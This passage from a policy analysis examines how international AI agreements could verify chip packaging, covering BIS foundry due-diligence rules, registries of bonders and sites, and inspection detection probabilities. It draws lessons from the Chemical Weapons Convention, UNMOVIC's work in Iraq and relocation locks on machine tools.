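The evidence about Huawei is much thinner than the evidence about AMD. Tongfu's 2016 reply mentions its customer HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, in a passage about the former AMD plants. The passage does not establish which HiSilicon chips Tongfu packaged, at which plant, or with whose technology. The reply also came two years before Huawei announced its first Ascend chips. According to Wilcox, Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang venture packages Ascends.

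Wilcox also points to Malaysia's May 2025 announcement of a project using Huawei's Ascend chips, which the government retracted within a day. But a plan to install Ascends in Malaysia is not evidence that anyone packages them there. The filings show that Tongfu had the opportunity to use AMD's technology for Huawei, but whether it did so is unknown.

### Objections from industry and the case for the rule

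The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, asked BIS for several changes. Its most persuasive objection is about timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the fab needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships the wafers. The package does not exist at that point, so the OSAT can describe only what it plans to make. The OSAT faces the same presumption when it exports the finished product, which provides a second check.

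The association also asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, since they are unlikely to be useful for AI training. A blanket exemption would bring back the combined-dies gap, because five such dies could make a package with nearly 50 billion transistors. The association anticipated this problem and suggested, as a fallback, that the exemption leave out chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as links between dies. That version would spare many harmless chips without weakening security much, provided that someone checks for the links.

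Fabs often put prototype designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and the association proposed exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Six hundred dies are too few for a large training run, but a customer can order more than one production run, so a yearly limit would be safer.

Its request to leave out "dummy" transistors, which fabs add only to make manufacturing more even, matters only when a company counts from the layout to settle a close case. The simpler way of counting uses only the die's area and the process, so dummies don't affect the result.

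The association also wanted clearer rules on who can attest. It argued that a company that only tests chips cannot verify the transistor count, and that an OSAT's approval should cover its subsidiaries. It asked BIS to accept a parent company's attestation for packaging plants in embargoed countries. This would help companies such as Amkor, which has a plant in Shanghai, but BIS would have to trust counts from plants that US officials may find hard to inspect.

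*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the rule, presents it as a way to hold fabs accountable for where their chips end up. On the same day, BIS put 16 companies on its trade blacklist, including Sophgo, the customer in the TSMC case. The case for the rule is that its presumption applies even to a new shell company on its first order, whereas a blacklist works only against companies the government has already identified. The rule also puts most of the reporting on a small number of fabs, and BIS expected only 375 additional licence applications a year.

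The Bureau of Industry and Security has since adopted a stricter check for certain chips sold to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale to test a sample from every shipment before export. The laboratory confirms the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth and connection speed. This kind of test would catch a chip such as Groq's, which passes a transistor count but exceeds the performance limit. However, it would be slower and more expensive, and would still cover only the chips that a company submits for export.

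## Whether a registry of assembly equipment could work

Researchers have published several detailed plans for verifying AI agreements, and most of the measures in them concern chips and data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight such plans into categories. Seven plans include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking chips through production, three include inspections inside fabs, and two include restrictions on exports of fab equipment. None of their categories covers a registry of assembly machines. They also found that the plans focus more on checking that known facilities comply than on stopping new chips from escaping oversight or finding hidden capacity.

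### Packaging in published proposals

Notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, propose monitoring HBM production, logic dies and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly. The notes suggest that inspectors could currently recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These signs would not distinguish a lower-grade AI package from a graphics card, because a GDDR accelerator has no HBM and gaming processors also have matrix circuits. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips, but someone would still have to check that plants were making only other kinds of chips.

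Even a very small amount of hardware can matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². At 250 trillion operations a second each, about 460 cards like the RTX Pro 6000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and five could perform 10²². A slow bonder could place 460 dies in under two hours. However, anyone who needed so few cards would probably find it easier to buy finished ones.

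*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the closest thing to a machine registry, a hypothetical scheme in which states report the location and identifying number of every advanced AI chip and of the machines that make them. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines at declared fabs, instruments on the machines would measure output, and analysts would watch suppliers' sales for signs of secret fabs. Baker designed the scheme for fabs, which are few and very large, and does not work out how it would apply to hundreds of packaging plants that may have bought their machines second-hand.

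Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab would be easier to find than the data centres an agreement would have to look for, so hidden data centres would become the weak point first. The argument does not apply to packaging. They say satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Fifty packaging machines drawing 7.6 kVA each, the rated maximum of the 2005 bonder described earlier, would use less than 0.4 MW, so a packaging line could fit into an ordinary industrial building without standing out.

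Other proposals include tools that would work for packaging, though they were meant for other targets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including plant inspections, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. It notes that local manufacture and older chips can defeat customs analysis, and a lower-grade AI package could involve both. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concentrates on proving what data centres compute. That would limit the harm from secretly packaged chips only if the chips ended up in data centres known to inspectors.

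Koopmanschap and Barten also leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their assessment. For packaging, these problems may matter more than the technology. An OSAT handles unreleased products for competing customers, few of whom would want an inspector to see those products.

### Four designs

An agreement could keep records of machines, sites, products or the activity of each machine.

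| Design | What it records | Who checks it | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine list | Model, serial number, owner and address | Makers supply sales records; inspectors look at machines | Tracing old machines through several owners | Resold machines, small makers, undeclared work on listed machines |
| Site list | Plants, owners, addresses and package types | National authorities, with international visits | Yearly updates and inspections | Secret plants, and work between visits |
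| Product declarations | Dies received, packages shipped and scrap | Inspectors compare accounts with stock and with fabs' records | Continuous bookkeeping and protection of trade secrets | Secret plants, and false accounts that agree with each other |
| Devices on machines | Number of placements, running time or movement | Makers or inspectors read the devices | Fitting thousands of machines of many models | Machines without a device, and the purpose of the dies |

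A registry could most naturally start from manufacturers' sales records, but these become unreliable after a machine is first resold. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a similar directory for chips, which would follow each one from the fab to its final owner. This method suits chips better than bonders, because new chips would be listed as they leave the fab and most unlisted old ones would matter much less within several years as they became obsolete. A bonder can remain useful for twenty years, so a registry that started with new machines would take about that long to cover the fleet unless inspectors also found the old ones.

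Someone also has to check that the listed machines are at their listed locations. For exported AI chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests screening by serial number, then having the powered-on chip produce a cryptographic proof of its identity. A twenty-year-old bonder cannot produce one, so the check would require a visit or a live video call. Video is cheaper but easier to fake, and the paper warns that AI could generate convincing live video of a compliant facility.

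A site list would be much easier to start. SEMI's commercial database, which probably lists fewer than 250 flip-chip plants, is a starting point, but governments would have to make registration compulsory. American officials already collect site addresses from OSATs that apply for the approved list. The paperwork looks manageable for a national authority. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that the British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year to collect information on their chemical activities, which is more than the likely number of flip-chip sites worldwide.

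Product declarations would work like nuclear accounting, in which states report how much nuclear material each facility holds and inspectors check those reports against what is there. Baker describes a useful addition called the "mailbox declaration." The operator reports certain materials as they arrive and must then hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. A packaging plant could do the same with each lot of advanced dies. This would delay every lot, and owners would object to having expensive dies sit in storage.

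Inspectors would not have to open every box. If a share f of the packages in a store is misdescribed, the number they must examine to find at least one with probability p is about

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Inspectors would need to sample about 230 packages to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was misdescribed if 1% were, and about 2,300 if 0.1% were. Sampling can only check packages that are still in the store. To detect packages that the plant shipped without ever entering them in its accounts, the inspectors also need records from the fab that made the dies.

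Devices on machines would follow Baker's idea of putting instruments on fab equipment. A counter on a bonder could record each placement, and a motion sensor could detect that someone had moved the machine. No supplier offers such a device for this purpose, but if each cost $5,000 to make and install, about 1% of the price of a new machine, fitting 5,000 bonders would cost $25 million. Technical work on many different models, some with computers from the early 2000s, and regular visits to check the devices for tampering would probably cost more.

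### Example 1: a machine list that is 95% complete

Suppose 5,000 bonders exist, which is within the range estimated earlier, and that a registry lists 95% of them. The number missing is

5,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 250

A hidden line needs only a few. Better coverage reduces the number but does not solve the problem until the list is almost perfect.

| Share of bonders listed | Bonders missing |
|---|---|
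| 95% | 250 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 5 |
| 99.98% | 1 |

Accounting for even 95% of machines that have passed through several owners would be a good result. Most of the missing 250 would be missing for innocent reasons. They would be spares in a warehouse, machines in university laboratories, or scrapped machines that somebody forgot to report, so inspectors who found one could not infer much from it.

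An incomplete list would still hinder some buyers. If 5% of bonders were unlisted and an outsider bought two at random from the whole fleet, the chance that both were unlisted would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The sale of a listed machine would require a report, and if nobody reported it, an inspector might notice that the machine was missing. This is the best argument for a machine list, but it applies only to companies or smugglers that have to buy on the open market. A government whose own companies already have bonders could avoid the problem, since those companies decide which machines to declare.

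### Undeclared work on a listed machine

A registered machine can also be used to break the rules without being moved. Placing a die for an AI accelerator takes the same movements as placing one for a games console, and the bonder's operator may not know which it is. Nvidia's GB202, for instance, goes into both gaming and workstation cards. A plant could truthfully declare 100,000 graphics processors, and whether packaging them broke an agreement would depend on what happened to them afterwards.

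Accelerator dies could be too small a share of a bonder's normal production to stand out. At 3,000 dies an hour, a bonder would take about 17 hours to place 50,000 accelerator dies, which would account for 0.28% of the 18 million placements it could make in a year. If the plant normally scraps 1% of its output, scrap would account for 180,000 placements, more than three times the number of accelerator dies. A counter would record the extra work correctly, but an inspector comparing the count with declared production could easily attribute the difference to scrap and test runs.

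Larger violations are easier to see at a small plant than at a big one. A million accelerators with one die each would be 5.6% of the yearly output of a plant with one bonder, which an auditor should notice, but 0.28% at a plant with twenty. Devices that count placements show how much a machine has worked, but they are most useful together with records of dies and customers, because only those records can show what the machine worked on.

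### Example 2: inspecting 30 of 300 sites a year

Suppose 300 sites are on a list, one of them is cheating, and inspectors choose 30 at random each year. If an inspection always detects the violation, the inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it in the first year. Over several years the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − s × d)ʸ

where s is the share of sites inspected each year, d the probability that an inspection detects the violation and y the number of years. Five years give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Inspectors who never repeated a site would visit 150 in that time and reach 50%, but a plant that had just had its visit would then know it was safe for years.

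It is optimistic to assume that every inspection succeeds. If the undeclared work takes 17 hours, inspectors will nearly always arrive when the line is doing something else, and will have to rely on stocks, records and conversations. If each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting the work, the five-year figure falls to 23%, and with a 20% chance it falls to 10%.

Better targeting can make up for some of this. Suppose analysts rank the sites by risk and inspectors spend 21 of their 30 visits on the 100 ranked riskiest. A cheating site in that group has a 21% chance of a visit each year, compared with 4.5% for a site outside it. The benefit depends on how accurately the analysts rank the sites. If their ranking were no better than chance, targeting would be slightly less likely than random selection to reach a cheating site over five years.

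Informants could help more. A line that makes a million packages a year might employ about 40 people. If each independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting it in any given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 10%. The table assumes that a report always leads to discovery.

| Inspection programme | Found within one year | Found within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Random, inspection always detects | 10% | 41% |
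| Random, inspection detects half the time | 5% | 23% |
| Random, inspection detects one time in five | 2% | 10% |
| Targeted, detects half the time, site ranked as risky | 10.5% | 43% |
| The same, plus informants | 19% | 66% |
| Targeted, detects half the time, site wrongly ranked as safe, plus informants | 12% | 47% |

The informant figure is the least reliable. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their information brings in, and paid three of them $83 million in one case. Such payments work where people can safely come forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness against a state, because so much depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If a security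 service has picked forty employees together, their chances of informing are not independent.

For comparison, Baker says the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, is a 90% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared facilities. To reach 90% within five years by choosing sites at random, the packaging inspectors would have to visit about 111 of the 300 sites a year if every visit to the cheating site exposed it, and 221 if half did. All these results assume that the cheating site is on the list. If it is not, inspectors could find it only through informants, intelligence or a missing batch of dies.

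### Ordinary chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The nearest working example of a site list is the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of "other chemical production facilities". States declare these plants, which make ordinary organic chemicals, because similar equipment could make weapons. Like flip-chip lines, this equipment has many legitimate uses, belongs mostly to private companies and involves their trade secrets.

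States send in declarations each year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a sample of the declared plants. According to the Indian National Authority CWC, only plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year are open to inspection. OPCW (2025) reports 137 inspections of these plants in 2024, which took 1,141 inspector-days, or about 8.3 each. If roughly 4,000 plants worldwide exceed that threshold (an assumed figure), about 3.4% were inspected that year.

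Packaging would need a much smaller programme for the same coverage. At 8.3 inspector-days a visit, 30 sites would take about 250 inspector-days. Visiting 250 flip-chip sites every year would take about 2,080, slightly less than the 2,223 that OPCW used for all its industry inspections in 2024. According to Baker, the IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022 and carried out some 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. That is roughly $50,000 per inspection, including equipment and analysis. At that rate, 250 visits would cost about $13 million a year.

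The chemical inspectors' experience with choosing sites is less encouraging. OPCW (2022) says it divides the uninspected plants in each country into thirds by relevance and draws about 70% of inspections from the most relevant third. But OPCW (2023) found that the relevance score had no significant effect on which plants it chose within each third. The choice is also political, because member states want inspections spread fairly. OPCW (2020) reports that the 169 inspections budgeted for 2019 reached 37 countries, just enough to meet its aim of covering at least half of those with plants to inspect. An agreement on packaging would face the same pressure to spread inspections across countries, even though more than half the OSAT sites in SEMI's 2024 count were in China and Taiwan.

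The long notice period before inspections is another weakness. India's National Authority CWC receives at least 120 hours' warning before an inspection of one of these plants. That may be acceptable for a large chemical plant, where production leaves residues in pipes and tanks that inspectors can sample. But in 120 hours, a packaging crew could finish 50,000 accelerator dies and return to its usual products several times over, and nothing on the bonder would reveal it. Nuclear inspections at declared facilities require at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours under the stricter agreements that Baker describes. Packaging inspections would need notice periods closer to those.

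The size threshold would also be hard to apply to packaging. For chemicals, it exempts small firms at little risk because a plant below it has limited capacity. But a packaging workshop with a single bonder could matter, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many laboratories and small electronics firms.

The convention does allow a state to demand a challenge inspection at nearly any location, declared or not. No state asked for one in 2024. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation, and a government that turns out to be wrong suffers diplomatically. A registry that relied on challenge inspections to find secret packaging lines might therefore have the authority to inspect but seldom use it.

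### Tagged equipment in Iraq

UN inspectors in Iraq ran something close to a machine registry. Part of their job was to make sure that dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and weapons uses, stayed in civilian use. A spokesman for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) told RFE/RL (2004) that the commission had tagged thousands of items, including fermenters and chemical vessels.

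It had exceptional powers. A report from the period, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, describes inspections without notice at factories, universities, military camps and even private houses. At sites that inspectors had visited before 1998, the new teams recorded what each building contained, looked for previously tagged equipment and applied fresh tags and seals. Between November 2002 and March 2003 they inspected 411 sites. So determined inspectors can build a detailed list of machines within months, at least in one country that is required to admit them.

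The list went out of date once the inspectors left, shortly before the American-led invasion of March 2003. After that, they could follow the sites only through satellite images. UN News' *90 Iraqi dual-use sites looted or razed* (2005) reported that about 90 of 353 sites had been looted or razed as of March 2005. In its next count, the commission examined images of 378 sites and found that 109 (29%) had been cleaned out to some degree (UNMOVIC, 2005). Monitored equipment and materials were entirely gone from 52 sites and partly gone from 44.

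Some of it reached scrapyards abroad. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Team Finds Parts of Banned Iraqi Missiles* (2004), an Associated Press report, describes 20 missile engines in a Jordanian scrapyard and other equipment that still carried UN tags. Fox News reported that experts used the serial number of an engine in Rotterdam to identify it as one that inspectors had tagged. People at the yard had seen between five and a dozen similar engines in the first two months of the year and thought others might have passed through unnoticed.

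The tags and serial numbers let experts establish what an object was and where it had come from once somebody had found it, but they could not show where a missing machine had gone. A serial number on a bonder would have the same limitation. A bonder might be even harder to trace, because it can be sold as a normal factory machine, whereas a missile engine in a scrapyard would look suspicious.

Tracking equipment in Iraq was harder than it would normally be under a working agreement, because the equipment disappeared amid war and looting. In most other respects it was easier, since inspectors covered a single country, had a Security Council mandate and could go anywhere. UNMOVIC warned in its review of the lessons from Iraq that such powers were unlikely to be a model for future inspections.

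UNMOVIC (2006) was more positive about trade controls, judging that its monitoring of dual-use imports and exports had given a high degree of confidence that nobody diverted those items to banned work. The commission was assessing its own system, but its judgment fits the rest of the record, since shipments cross a border at a known time and have a seller who can confirm them. A similar rule for bonders would catch cross-border sales by honest exporters. It would not affect machines already inside a country, and China, Taiwan and several other places have plenty of them.

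### Relocation locks on machine tools

Some makers of precision machine tools, including DMG Mori, fit a device that detects when someone has moved the machine. The machine then won't run until the maker confirms the new location and unlocks it. The device supports export control, because the most accurate tools can shape parts for missiles and uranium centrifuges, and a maker that sells one to an approved factory wants to know if it goes somewhere else.

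A bonder resembles such a tool in the ways relevant to the device, since it weighs a couple of tonnes, is controlled by a computer and needs careful setting up after a move. A lock would also close a gap in the makers' records, because the second owner would have to contact the maker before using the machine.

An export licence for a controlled machine tool can name the place where the buyer may use it, which gives the maker a strong reason to fit a lock and the buyer a reason to accept one. But ordinary bonders mostly need no such licence. A maker that added locks on its own would annoy customers who often rearrange their factories, and would lose some of them to competitors that didn't.

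Locks would also reach the fleet slowly. If 5,000 bonders last 12 years on average and are replaced at a steady rate, about 417 new ones enter service each year. After five years, 42% of the fleet would have locks, leaving about 2,900 bonders without them. Retrofitting older machines would speed this up, but their owners would first have to admit to having them, which is the same problem as with the missing 250.

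There is little public evidence on how well the locks resist a skilled owner, and makers do not seem to publish how many diversions they have caught. A lock probably stops a dealer or a small company more reliably than a state whose engineers can spend months on the controller. It is designed to detect movement, so it would not stop someone from packaging the wrong dies on a machine that stays in place.

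### A site list without a machine list

One argument for listing sites instead of bonders is that there are far fewer of them. Perhaps 250 plants do flip-chip work, compared with 4,000 to 11,000 bonders. Plants are also harder to move, and they have addresses, tax records, employees and suppliers. Baker reports that the IAEA has about 700 facilities under safeguards and takes a physical inventory at most of them once a year, so even SEMI's full list of more than 820 sites would not be far beyond what an international agency already manages.

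A compulsory list would also make violations easier to prove. At present, an inspector who found a flip-chip line in an unmarked building would have to show what it had packaged. If every lawful line had to be on the list, an unlisted line would itself be a violation, even if the last accelerator had left the building weeks earlier. Suppliers could help with little effort. A substrate company or bonder maker that received an order from an unlisted address would have a simple reason to refuse or report it, without having to judge whether the product was an AI chip.

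A listed commercial OSAT that took on secret work would risk losing its other customers, and would have to hide the work from hundreds of employees and from inspectors who might come every year. The list could therefore push violations out of the plants with the best equipment and the most experienced staff, and into small new workshops that would have to learn the process on scarce dies.

The worry is about small new workshops, because a hidden line needs so few machines. Nuclear inspection shows the risk of building a system around declared sites. Baker notes that the IAEA's original safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of secret sites mainly or entirely from intelligence services. Those sites held reactors and enrichment plants, which are far larger than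 a packaging line, and enrichment can also leave traces of uranium for inspectors to collect.

It is also hard to decide which sites to list. Some machines that assemble circuit boards can place flip chips as well, and so can bonders in research laboratories. Listing every site with such a machine would lose the advantage of a short list. If the list includes only commercial packaging plants, finding a bonder somewhere else would not prove a violation, and that would have been the easiest kind to prove. A reasonable compromise would be to list any site that assembles logic dies above a certain size, whatever machine it uses. This would leave out most laboratories and phone-chip lines, and would base the duty to register on die size, which an inspector can measure with a ruler. Sites that assemble only smaller dies would not have to register, even though several small dies can do the work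 of one large die if the task divides easily.

A site list alone would not find a line hidden by a government with its own supply of dies, and the loss of commercial customers would not deter that government. The list would be much more useful against a private company, which has to buy its inputs from suppliers that could check the list, so hiding a line would carry a real risk of discovery. The list would cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year if inspectors visited every site.
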